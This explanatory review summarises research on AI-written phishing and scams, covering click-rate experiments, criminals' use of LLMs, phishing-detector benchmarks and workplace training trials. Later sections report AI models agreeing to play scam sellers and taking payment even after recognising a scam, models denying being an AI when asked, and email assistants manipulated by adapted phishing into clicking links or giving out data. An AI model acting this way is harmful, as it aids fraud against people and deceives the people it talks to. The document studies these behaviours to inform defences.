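Voice calls are closer to the bank-alert scam because the caller controls the pace. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on LLM-written phishing, describes a 2025 test of AI voice phishing. About half of the people targeted disclosed sensitive information, "including one-third despite a clear warning". It is unclear whether a third of the people who were warned disclosed something, or a third of those who disclosed something had been warned. The test also can't show whether the AI was unusually persuasive, because there are no results for human callers making the same requests.

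### AI-written emails compared with human ones

The usual benchmark for AI-written phishing is an older study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups.

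| Email | Tailored to | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam about a research seminar | University members in general | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers in general | 54% |
| Written by AI | Each recipient | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | Each recipient | 56% |

The AI did as well as the experts, and human corrections added almost nothing. But each group had only about 25 people, so a 54% click rate is 13 or 14 clicks. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 35% to 71%, so the AI could be considerably better or worse than the experts.

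The gap between 54% and 12% doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the adapted spam also differed from the AI's emails in its story and in how much information about the recipient it used. The spam was a single message that the researchers had made less suspicious until email programs stopped blocking it. Human experts also reached 54%, with one email for their whole group of recipients. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can write good phishing emails, and that good phishing emails work better than a mediocre one.

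The AI's clearer advantage was cost. When the researchers did its work by hand for four targets, collecting information and writing an email took an average of 34 minutes per target. The AI did it for about four cents each. At those rates, 1,000 targets would take about 14 weeks of full-time work by hand or cost about $40 with the AI, not counting the cost of developing the software. Using an economic model rather than data on criminals' actual profits, Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences.

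Other comparisons between human and AI writers give mixed results. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested lateral phishing emails, which come, or seem to come, from someone inside the recipient's own organisation. The study took place in an educational organisation and compared one human email with one LLM email on each of three topics. The LLM's emails could be as effective as the human ones, and on one topic the LLM's email did better on every measure. However, like the study of nine emails sent to 62,000 employees, it used so few emails that its results reflect those particular emails more than whether a human or an LLM wrote them.

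However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which human-written emails were more effective than GPT-written ones. LLMs have improved greatly since then, so this result may no longer hold. Heiding and colleagues note that AI needed human help to match experts in several 2023 studies, but their own AI no longer needed it a year later.

### How a small experiment became an industry statistic

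People now cite the same two percentages as facts about real attacks. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), a post on the company's security blog, says "we are seeing" click rates of 54% when criminals use AI in phishing, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. The post doesn't describe any data behind these figures.

The two rates very probably come from the experiment with 101 people, since Microsoft is unlikely to have measured exactly the same rates among real criminals. Microsoft's annual security report (2025) also cites that experiment for the claim that AI could make phishing 50 times more profitable. A Microsoft graphic attributes the 54% to "AI-automated phishing emails", and the researchers describe their emails the same way.

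If the figures do come from the experiment, they describe 13 or 14 clicks by people at universities who had agreed to receive emails, so they don't show how often real AI phishing succeeds. The 12% is also a low baseline. The average response to phishing was 21% in Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis of field experiments, and 54% is about 2.6 times that rather than 4.5 times.

The blog post also calls the rise from 12% to 54% a 450% increase, but the higher rate is 4.5 times the lower one, so the increase is 350%. Chen and colleagues repeat the two click rates in their introduction as results of "AI-enabled phishing operations", so readers may mistake them for independent real-world evidence.

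### Older volunteers and workplace details

A later test produced much lower click rates. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, with each person receiving one to three. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link, so about 4.5% of the emails succeeded.

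This doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students. The two experiments used different emails, and the AI in the earlier one had researched each recipient. The older volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more suspicious. Some came from a seniors' computer club, whose members probably know more about the internet than most people their age. The test included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

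Heiding and Lermen also report results for each of the five companies' models, ranging from no clicks on 40 emails to eight clicks on 91. These differences are weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another, because there were only 12 clicks in total and each email was worded differently.

A click can still matter. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

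Personal details may explain part of the gap between the two tests. *Engineered Persuasion*, the September 2026 study that collected comments about urgency, mainly tested the effect of such details. Its researchers asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs and had an LLM write phishing emails that used progressively more of their answers. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and said, for each one, whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

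| Information available to the LLM | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More information made people more willing to click, but the increase wasn't steady, and only the fullest version had a clear effect compared with the most basic one. In the fullest version, the LLM usually had the supposed sender mention the coworker, so a familiar name may have mattered more than the amount of detail. The researchers didn't assign this feature separately, so they can't tell the two effects apart.

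Personal details could also make an email less convincing. About a third of the comments on personal relevance counted against the email, often because the LLM had guessed wrongly about someone's work. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans, saying "I don't do lesson plans". An AI scam agent with inaccurate information might therefore do worse than one that kept its message general.

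The emails also changed what people said they would do instead of clicking. As the LLM was given more information, reporting the email fell from 37% to 28% of these responses, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave the same way at work, employers could find it harder to notice personalised phishing, even when it fails.

The rates of 32–43% measure stated intentions, so they can't be compared with real click rates. Comparing the four versions with each other is more informative, because every participant saw all of them.

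### Does AI-written fraud rely on urgency?

AI-written phishing seems to rely less on scarcity than human-written phishing does, but most of the evidence comes from messages that researchers generated. Chen and colleagues report that human-written phishing relies heavily on authority and scarcity, while LLM-written phishing tends to combine a broader set of persuasion principles.

They also scored existing collections of LLM-written phishing for six principles. The collections covered emails, one-off voice phishing messages and scripts for longer voice phishing conversations. Scarcity was present but scored relatively low. The longer conversations made far more use of three other principles than the one-off voice messages did:

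| Principle | One-off voice message | Longer voice conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Liking (being friendly or similar to the target) | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocity (offering help that invites something in return) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Social proof (claiming that other people have done the same) | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The scripts were friendly and authoritative from the start, and offers of help became more common as the conversation went on. This pattern resembles the patient trust-building in romance-baiting more than the 30-minute deadline in a fake bank alert. An AI scam agent that worked this way would set few of the deadlines that consumer advice tells people to look for.

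These results should be treated with caution. Chen and colleagues warn that the collections came from different sources and were generated in different ways. The differences between them therefore can't be attributed to the length or form of the conversation. The longer conversations scored highest on all six principles, including scarcity, perhaps because a longer text has more room for every tactic. The turn-by-turn analysis covers only the first six turns in which the caller tries to manipulate the target, and scammers may set deadlines later than that.

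Scarcity scores may also miss deadlines that come with a threat, and they don't show whether a tactic works on anyone.

An LLM can write with or without urgency, depending on its instructions. Heiding and Lermen asked for a calm message, and one of the emails that fooled older volunteers was a relaxed offer of free coffee. In the 2024 experiment, the published examples from the human experts and from the AI both gave an application deadline, which the experts had deliberately included as a form of scarcity. The deadline therefore can't explain any difference between the human and the AI, and we can't tell from the experiment whether either email needed it.

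*Engineered Persuasion* gives a hint of what people notice when the LLM can choose its own tactics. Participants mentioned urgency in 11.7% of their explanations of why an email was or wasn't convincing, and the email's relevance to them in 46.4%. This may be because few of the emails were urgent or because urgency mattered less to people than relevance did, but we can't tell which from these figures.

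Chen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study of AI-written phishing in which scarcity-based messages were easier to recognise, while adding authority made people less accurate. If this holds generally, a scammer who uses an LLM would have a reason to ask it for messages with fewer deadlines. But studies of human-written phishing have found conflicting effects of scarcity and authority, and one study of AI-written messages can't resolve the conflict.

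None of the experiments described here varied urgency during a live conversation with an AI, so they provide no direct evidence on whether setting a deadline, or waiting in silence for an answer, gets an AI scam agent more compliance. Gressel and colleagues compared an LLM with a human, and the voice test measured what people disclosed. According to the review, researchers also don't yet know whether LLMs that adapt their tactics to a victim's replies change what the victim does.

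### What criminals use LLMs for

Inside scam compounds, LLMs mostly help human workers rather than acting as scam agents themselves. Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies that fit the conversation. A worker then copied the text into the chat.

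Automation was less common. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described trials of it, such as having an LLM vary the opening messages or help one worker keep up several chats at once. There were reports of LLMs automating the first contact with targets, but no reports of LLMs fully automating the weeks of trust-building or a whole fraud.

Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. A phishing email costs four cents, but a romance-baiting conversation can involve many messages a day for months, and compounds pay their captive workers little and charge them for their keep. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as models become cheaper and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. The insiders were describing 2024 and 2025, so it may have changed already.

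An LLM could potentially take over the work of the 87% of staff who hold scripted conversations, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that work LLMs already do. The paper's abstract applies the figure to scam labour in general, although it comes from a single division and other compounds may divide the work differently.

The 34 insiders aren't a random sample of scammers either. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the region, and most of the wider group they interviewed were trafficked workers. A low-level worker may not know what the compound's software team is testing. All 34 used ChatGPT, which is still strong evidence that its use was routine where they worked, but we can't tell from this what share of scam groups worldwide use it.

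Gressel and colleagues expect senior staff to keep making the urgent demands for money at the end of a romance-baiting scam, even if LLMs take over the earlier stages. In a fake bank alert scam, by contrast, the pressure starts with the first message and the whole fraud can be over within an hour, so a clumsy agent has no long relationship to ruin. Criminals may be more willing to automate that kind of scam from start to finish, though the interviews don't cover it.

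Microsoft reports that criminals now use AI throughout their attacks, including to research targets, write messages and create fake identities. But it says that a human typically still directs the attack, and that fully autonomous AI isn't running the campaigns. Microsoft sells security products and so has a reason to emphasise the threat, which makes its statement that humans are still in charge somewhat more credible. However, it mainly observes attacks on organisations and their accounts, and would see little of the private chats between scammers and individual victims.

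Criminals also don't need AI agents to reach huge numbers of people. Tycoon2FA, a subscription phishing service, sent tens of millions of emails a month and at its peak accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft was blocking. Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in March 2026. Bulk email was already cheap, but an AI scam agent would make it cheaper to carry on the conversation after someone replies.

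### Why nobody knows how much AI fraud costs

In its first count of AI-related complaints, the FBI recorded 22,364 for 2025, about 2% of all the complaints it received that year. Losses from them came to more than $893 million, about 4% of the total. The average loss was roughly $40,000 a complaint, nearly twice the overall average. AI may not be the reason for the difference, because people who lose a lot may be more likely to investigate how the scammer fooled them, and scammers may use AI more in investment fraud, where losses are large anyway.

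The FBI's count of AI-related fraud depends on whether victims notice AI and mention it. They may suspect AI when a video looks strange, but a well-translated text message gives them little reason to. All 34 insiders used ChatGPT in their conversations, and probably few of their victims knew. If groups that use LLMs were behind just a tenth of the $8.6 billion in reported investment fraud losses, that would be $860 million, almost as much as the FBI's figure for all AI-related fraud.

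Some victims make the opposite mistake. A person who can't believe a stranger was so convincing may blame a deepfake when the caller was just a good actor. Complaints alone can't show how often this happens. Most victims also never report the fraud to an agency, so complaints would greatly undercount frauds that use AI even if everyone who complained identified AI correctly.

Other counts suggest very different levels of criminal AI use because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues cite an FBI figure of $10.3 million for losses to phishing that involved LLMs in 2025, which is barely 1% of the AI-related total. Phishing losses are small in general because the FBI records many of the frauds that follow a phishing message under other headings, such as investment fraud or business email compromise. The same review cites a security company's finding that 82.6% of the phishing emails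 it analysed showed signs of AI use. This figure measures emails rather than losses, and it depends on software that guesses whether an AI wrote a text. The software might also count an email that a scammer wrote and an LLM only corrected.

Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI wouldn't show how much money people lost because of AI. If a scammer uses ChatGPT to translate messages that a bilingual colleague would otherwise have translated, the victim may lose the same amount either way. If ChatGPT lets the scammer reach people whose language nobody in the compound knows, the whole loss may be due to AI. Both cases would look the same in the FBI's figures.

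## Can software detect scams, and does urgency give them away?

Software catches many scams, but urgent wording is an unreliable clue. Plenty of genuine messages are urgent, and romance-baiting scammers stay friendly for weeks before mentioning a deadline. In a benchmark of ten phishing detectors, most caught a smaller share of phishing when an LLM had written it. Few independent tests have covered software that monitors phone calls.

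### What software can see at each point

Software could intervene at three points in the fake bank alert. If the scammer uses a commercial LLM to write the text, the company that runs the model can refuse the request or close the account. The company sees the scammer's instructions and every draft, but not who receives the text or whether anyone pays. It may struggle to tell a scammer's request from a real bank's, since both want a short message about a suspicious payment. It sees nothing if the scammer runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

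The phone company or email provider that carries a message can see where it came from and whether thousands of other people received the same one, but not the instructions behind it. If the conversation moves to an encrypted app, as it usually does in romance-baiting, the app's operator can't read the messages either.

An assistant on the recipient's own phone or in her inbox can read the message after decryption. It may also have information the carrier lacks, such as whether she has an account with the bank mentioned in the message. But it has access to only one person's messages, so a mass mailing can look like a personal note.

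### Ten phishing detectors

Chen and colleagues tested five detectors from academic research and five from industry on public collections of messages. Their benchmark also measured false alarms on harmless messages written by both people and LLMs. Engineers call the hit rate "recall".

| Detector | Recall, human-written | Recall, LLM-written | False alarms, human-written | False alarms, LLM-written |
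|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScamLLM (academic) | 87% | 64% | 25% | 26% |
| SecureNet (academic) | 83% | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| XGBoost (academic) | 65% | 65% | 30% | 37% |
| T5-phishing (academic) | 64% | 56% | 55% | 63% |
| PiMRef (academic) | 4% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| PhishingV3 (industry) | 62% | 55% | 3% | 13% |
| SpamAssassin (industry) | 42% | 27% | 3% | 7% |
| Phishing Email Agent (industry) | 22% | 43% | 6% | 11% |
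| Rspamd (industry) | 14% | 31% | 2% | 12% |
| SpamScanner (industry) | 5% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

Seven of the ten detectors caught less of the LLM-written phishing than of the human-written phishing, and nine raised more false alarms on harmless messages written by LLMs. SecureNet did best on human-written messages, with a d′ of about 2.6, but its d′ fell to 1.6 on LLM-written ones.

Two industry tools, Rspamd and Phishing Email Agent, caught about twice as much LLM-written phishing as human-written phishing, but only Phishing Email Agent got better at telling phishing from harmless messages. Its d′, which measures that ability, rose from about 0.8 to 1.1. Rspamd flagged more messages of every kind, including five times as many harmless ones, and its d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.7.

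The benchmark doesn't show that LLM authorship alone caused these differences, because the human and LLM collections came from different sources. Averages like those in the table also depend heavily on which LLMs wrote the messages. In a later comparison that kept the instructions the same and changed only the model, SecureNet caught 7% of the phishing from a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost caught 88%.

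The figures probably understate what a large email provider can do, because the main benchmark concentrated on text. When Chen and colleagues added email headers, which record the sender and the route a message took, recall rose from 75% to 98% for PhishingV3 and from 35% to 66% for SpamAssassin. It barely changed for PiMRef and SpamScanner. The comparison measured only recall, so we can't tell whether the detectors got better at telling phishing from genuine email or just flagged more of both.

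### Urgent wording as a clue

Many filters add up evidence and flag a message when its score reaches a threshold. Suppose a filter flags messages at five points, and gives three for a request to log in and two and a half for a deadline. An email with both scores 5.5 and gets flagged. The same request without the deadline scores three and gets through, though it is just as dangerous. The filter's owner could lower the threshold to three, but then the filter would also flag every genuine request to log in.

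Chen and colleagues found that the LLM-written phishing that detectors missed tended to be softer, more conversational and less urgent than the phishing they caught. In a set of phishing emails that an LLM had reworded, explicit urgency cues were about 15 percentage points less common in the missed emails than in the caught ones. But mentions of logins and accounts were 36 to 38 points less common, so urgency was probably not the main reason detectors caught the emails.

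The emails SecureNet missed scored higher on scarcity as a broad persuasion principle, even though they contained fewer explicit urgency cues. All these results are correlations, and removing an email's deadline often changes other things about it too.

Flagging every urgent message would also block real fraud alerts, and customers would lose the chance to stop a theft. Chen and colleagues warn that LLM-based detectors can give too much weight to urgency and too little to whether the context is legitimate.

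False alarms matter more than benchmark scores suggest because most messages are genuine. Suppose an inbox receives 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing, and SecureNet performs as it did on LLM-written messages:

- It flags 66.5% of the 100 phishing emails, or about 67.
- It flags 12.03% of the 9,900 genuine emails, or about 1,191.
- Of the 1,258 emails it flags, 67 are phishing, or about 5%.

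In the benchmark, 88% of the LLM-written messages that SecureNet flagged were phishing. But more than half of the benchmark messages were phishing, and in an inbox where only 1% are, the same detector would be right much less often when it flagged a message. For half of its warnings in that inbox to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.7%.

### Why content filters missed romance-baiting

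Romance-baiting is even harder for software to detect, because most of the conversation looks nothing like fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested three tools that developers use to screen LLM output: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had an LLM generate 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 messages a day. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism.

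The abstract reports that the filters detected 0.0% of the conversations, although they did flag some. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8%, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%. Gressel and colleagues counted all of these as false positives because the flagged remarks were innocent. In one case, a filter classed affectionate teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A conversation counted as flagged if any one message triggered the filter, so the 18.8% for OpenAI's tool amounts to roughly one mistaken flag per 1,000 to 1,700 messages.

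The tools failed for three reasons. OpenAI's tool and Perspective mainly detect abusive or harmful language, and they also missed all the more obvious scams in the test. Llama Guard has categories that cover fraud, but compliments and questions about someone's day don't fit them. Finally, all three tools classified each message separately, but romance-baiting can be recognised only from the whole conversation.

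The test conversations also covered only the first contact and the trust-building. They stopped before the final stage, when scammers ask for money and the urgent demands usually begin. The filters might still catch those demands, but the result shows that they are unlikely to help during the weeks when a warning could still prevent the first payment.

Llama Guard did much better on scams with more obvious signs. It flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer made urgent threats about tax, and 75.6% of those in which an online buyer pretended to have overpaid and wanted the difference back. Urgency may have helped Llama Guard detect the tax scams, but they also contained threats and demands for money. An LLM wrote these conversations to include the typical features of a tax scam, which probably made them easier to recognise than real ones.

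Gressel and colleagues suggest that software should instead follow a conversation over time and look for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. They didn't test this. Such a system would need access to weeks of private messages, and it would have to avoid flagging the many real couples who become close quickly and then discuss money.

### Detecting scams during calls and chats

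A detector that monitors a phone call has to warn the victim before they read out a passcode. Waiting gives it more evidence but makes the warning more likely to come too late. *One Size Fits All?*, a 2025 paper on phone-scam detection, describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues that found this trade-off between accuracy and speed, and found that LLMs missed many scam calls.

*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tested scam-detection software on calls still in progress. The software could make useful predictions before a call ended, but the researchers didn't measure how soon after the start of the fraud it made them. A correct warning two minutes before the end of a call is too late if the victim gave up the passcode a minute earlier. The English calls were also scripted dialogues with synthetic voices, without the interruptions and background noise of real calls. The researchers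 advise against letting such software block calls automatically.

For text chats, the hardest cases are harmless conversations that begin the way scams do. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a detector on 76 such conversations, and it wrongly flagged five (6.6%). Its main weakness was chats that continued after a wrong-number message, also a common opening in romance-baiting. The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound on the false alarm rate in actual use, but their 95% confidence interval runs up to 14.5%. They wrote the test conversations themselves, so real chats could give a different rate.

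Phone companies already offer scam detection for calls, but there is little independent evidence on how well it works. Google's Scam Detection analyses calls on the phone and warns the user if the caller's speech resembles known frauds. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, it is off by default and doesn't catch every scam. Android Authority's *Pixel phones could soon monitor outgoing calls for scams, too* (2026) reported that it covered only incoming calls as of August 2026. It could help when the fake fraud department rings the woman with the bank alert, but not if she rings the number in the text message.

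Google (2025) cites an evaluation by the security firm Leviathan that ranked Android phones above the iPhone for default protection against scams. Google calls the evaluation independent, although it was funded, and a ranking doesn't show what share of scam calls any phone catches. A reviewer at Android Authority had someone stage a scam call to an early version of the feature and concluded, "I would have been scammed". This is also weak evidence, because it was one person's trial of unfinished software.

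In November 2026, the South Korean carrier KT launched a detector that analyses a caller's speaking speed and tone as well as the content of the call (차, 2026, *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬*). In principle, this could pick up pressure that a transcript wouldn't show. It might work less well against an AI voice that stays calm, and the launch is not evidence that the detector works. Nine days later, Kim (2026), in *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?*, reported criticism of the country's carriers for failing to block voice phishing effectively.

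Software can also ignore the wording and check who is calling. Google has introduced a feature that warns users when a caller impersonates their bank, and another that detects calls faking the number of a personal contact. The second works only if both people use Google's phone app. Checks like these don't depend on urgency, so a scammer can't evade them by sounding relaxed. But they can't help when the scammer calls from their own number, as an investment or romance scammer normally would.

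### AI assistants that read email

Some people now let an AI assistant handle their email, so a scammer may have to persuade the assistant instead of the person. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested assistants built on different LLMs by giving each one an email and letting it choose what to do. Reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing counted as detection, while clicking a link, giving out information or drafting an unsafe reply counted as compliance.

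All six LLMs in the main test detected every phishing email from older public collections. Four did much worse on new emails that the researchers had adapted to each LLM. Qwen3.7-Plus detected none of the new emails and complied with 83% of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 still detected them all and complied with none. A perfect score on old phishing emails is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will handle new ones.

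The researchers scored 180 of these results for persuasion principles. Emails with scarcity or urgency were less likely to escape detection (φ = −0.20) and less likely to get compliance (φ = −0.15). Both relationships are weak, since φ measures how far two yes-or-no features go together on a scale from −1 to 1. With 180 emails, the compliance result is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05), and the researchers looked at several principles, which makes a chance finding more likely. Requests that seemed to continue work already under way were more likely to succeed.

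Tan and colleagues then tested this on two LLMs by replacing the emails' appeal to continuing work with appeals to authority and urgency.

| Version of the emails | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected | Gemini 3.5 Flash: complied | GPT-5.4: detected | GPT-5.4: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Without the appeal to continuing work | 92% | 8% | 58% | 0% |
| With authority and urgency instead | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

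Judging by the percentages, each LLM probably received about 12 phishing emails per version. If so, GPT-5.4 went from detecting three to all 12, which is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence on compliance is much weaker, because the two LLMs together complied with only three of the original emails. Removing the appeal to continuing work also accounts for part of the improvement, and no version added urgency without authority.

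A high detection rate can also come from general suspicion, as it does in people. In a further test on nine other LLMs, GPT-5.6 detected all 11 phishing emails in one batch but also reported five of the nine harmless ones. Qwen-Max reported none of the harmless emails, but it also detected none of the phishing emails and complied with ten of the 11 requests. An assistant that behaved like GPT-5.6 would protect its owner from fraud but might also report a real message from the bank.

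These results don't show that urgency puts people on their guard. LLMs are trained on a great deal of advice about phishing, much of which describes urgency as a warning sign, and they may just be applying that advice. An LLM also has no savings to lose, and a deadline doesn't leave it short of time to think. Students in the secret-code experiment had attended lectures on online risks, yet the urgent request roughly tripled their odds of complying.

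If assistants screen out urgent phishing more reliably than other phishing, scammers will have a reason to use less urgency. More of the scams that reach people may then lack the urgency that people have learned to recognize them by.

### AI models asked to commit fraud

The company that runs an LLM could stop a scam before anyone receives it, but current models differ widely in whether they refuse to help. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) asked ten models to play the seller in a common marketplace scam, where the buyer prepays delivery of a free item that never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, so nobody lost any money.

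The sellers refused or warned the buyer in 196 of the 1,200 conversations, or 16%. Most of these cases came from two models. Grok refused all 120 times, and Muse stopped to warn the buyer in almost half of its conversations. The other eight models took part nearly every time. Of all conversations, 61% ended with the buyer paying in advance.

Squire argues that refusal rates alone are misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in seven of its 120 conversations, but in 88 others it agreed that the buyer didn't have to pay until delivery. It took an advance payment in the remaining 25. Judged by refusals alone, it would look about as unsafe as models that took the money three or four times as often. Models also didn't always stop when they recognised the scam. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid.

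We can't infer from these rates how many people would pay. The buyers were LLMs instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. Because each model played both sides, a model that made a suspicious buyer would also look like a safer seller. Only the most guarded type of buyer usually held out, and it was instructed not to give in to urgency or pressure, so we can't tell from the experiment whether urgency works.

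The study also unexpectedly found that an AI system can ignore a warning from another AI system. Developers train LLMs to ignore instructions that outsiders slip into a conversation. In one case, the seller warned the buyer not to pay, but the buyer mistook the warning for one of these instructions and paid anyway. An assistant that handles someone's messages could make the same mistake with a real warning.

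Other benchmarks from 2026 measure different things, so their refusal rates can't be compared with Squire's. According to Squire, FraudBench scores a model's reply in a single exchange, while a framework by Mai and colleagues scores how much a model helps a human scammer over several turns.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model playing a human would admit to being an AI. They put five direct questions or challenges to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each, and every model denied being an AI every time. Newer models may behave differently, but someone who suspects that an online friend is an AI shouldn't take a denial as evidence that the friend is human.

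## Do training and warnings help people resist?

In large randomised trials, workplace training has reduced clicks on phishing emails by less than two percentage points at best. Warnings that appear just before someone clicks or pays are more effective, but they also stop people from using genuine links and making safe payments. None of the studies described here separately tested the usual advice to treat urgency as a sign of a scam.

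### Why people who click once tend to click again

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In a university study of 192,840 such emails, Hydari and colleagues found that employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. If the lessons worked well, employees who had just seen one should have been less likely to click.

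A gap would appear even if the lessons had no effect, so this one doesn't show that they backfired. The people who click on a first phishing email include more of those who were already likely to click. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees click on 30% of phishing emails and the other 800 click on 10%, whatever lessons they see. The first email catches 60 people from the first group and 80 from the second. Of these 140 people, 26 (19%) click on the second email, compared with 114 (13%) of the 860 who avoided the first.

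Comparing employees only with themselves creates an error in the other direction. If someone clicks on two of ten emails at random, the other nine include one click (11%) for each email they clicked on and two (22%) for each email they avoided. A click would therefore seem to make people more careful even if it had no effect. Using this method, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click and its lesson lowered the chance of clicking next time by almost nine percentage points, a result they dismiss as a statistical artefact.

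Their main method adjusts for employees' earlier clicks and reports, their jobs and other lasting differences. With it, the researchers estimate that clicking and getting the lesson that follows raises the chance of clicking next time by about 7.1 percentage points. They consider this probably an upper limit, because the adjustment can't capture every lasting difference. A model they consider more conservative gives a lower limit of 1.4 points. If the effect is that small, stable differences between people would explain 85–90% of the increase that simpler analyses found.

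The increase also depended on the lesson:

| Lesson page | Increase in chance of clicking next time (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None of the features the researchers examined | 6.2 |
| Discussed emotions or mental shortcuts | 1.3 |
| Also encouraged people to report suspicious emails | 0.1 |

People who saw pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email clicked again slightly more often. However, the university didn't assign the pages at random. It used the emotional framing only after emails that appealed to curiosity. People clicked again less often after those emails, but either the emails or the framing could explain the lower rate.

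Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly lesson page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is harmless. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who closed it quickly or let it time out. That fits the theory, but people who read the page may differ from people who don't. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't show whether the lessons made people more or less likely to click again.

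### Trials that left some employees untrained

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) had the comparison group that Hydari and colleagues lacked. UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group.

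The choice of email mattered far more. A fake message about an Outlook password caught 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy caught 30.8%. Employees also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, and about 10% clicked in a typical month. More than half of visits to the lesson pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons.

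The effect may therefore have been larger than average among people who saw a lesson. If a third of the trained groups had seen one by the time a typical email arrived, and the lessons affected nobody else, the 1.7-point average would mean an effect of about five points among those who had. But the content of the lesson may not have caused the effect. The error page didn't tell the control group that the email was a test, so the trained groups may have benefited simply from finding out that they had fallen for one.

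A smaller trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), supports that suspicion. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training slightly reduced failures, but no more than emails that only warned employees of consequences if they failed again. In a 15-month experiment by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) with more than 14,000 employees, those who received lessons failed more often than those who received none.

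Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, trained people before testing them, rather than training only those who clicked on a test email. They randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company to video lessons, video lessons with interactive exercises, or no training until after the test. Within three months, each person received one simulated phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

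This result is weaker evidence against training than the title suggests, because the untrained group had only 462 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from a click rate about two percentage points lower with training to one 3.5 points higher, so the study can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

Training may also have helped more with the most convincing emails. Its effect was nine to ten points better on these hard emails than on easy ones. But if the company spread the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people received a hard one, and the researchers had predicted that interactive training would help more with easy emails. A new trial should test the finding before anyone relies on it.

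A brief message just before an attack might work better than a lesson months earlier. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested this at a large Norwegian hospital. Their message used cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, to discourage staff from making excuses for risky behaviour.

The researchers randomly assigned about 830 staff to a security questionnaire with or without the message, then sent everyone a simulated phishing email. Among those who completed the questionnaire and received the email, 14 of the 32 who had seen the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who hadn't (65%).

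A drop of 21 points would be far larger than any in the workplace trials, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 45 points to a rise of three. The study's planned test, which also included the staff who didn't answer the questionnaire, found no significant difference (p = 0.22). A trial would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, and far more to detect a smaller one.

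### The best case for training

Compulsory lessons might work better than pages that people can close at once. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to finish a short course before returning to normal work. The emails' success rate halved within six months.

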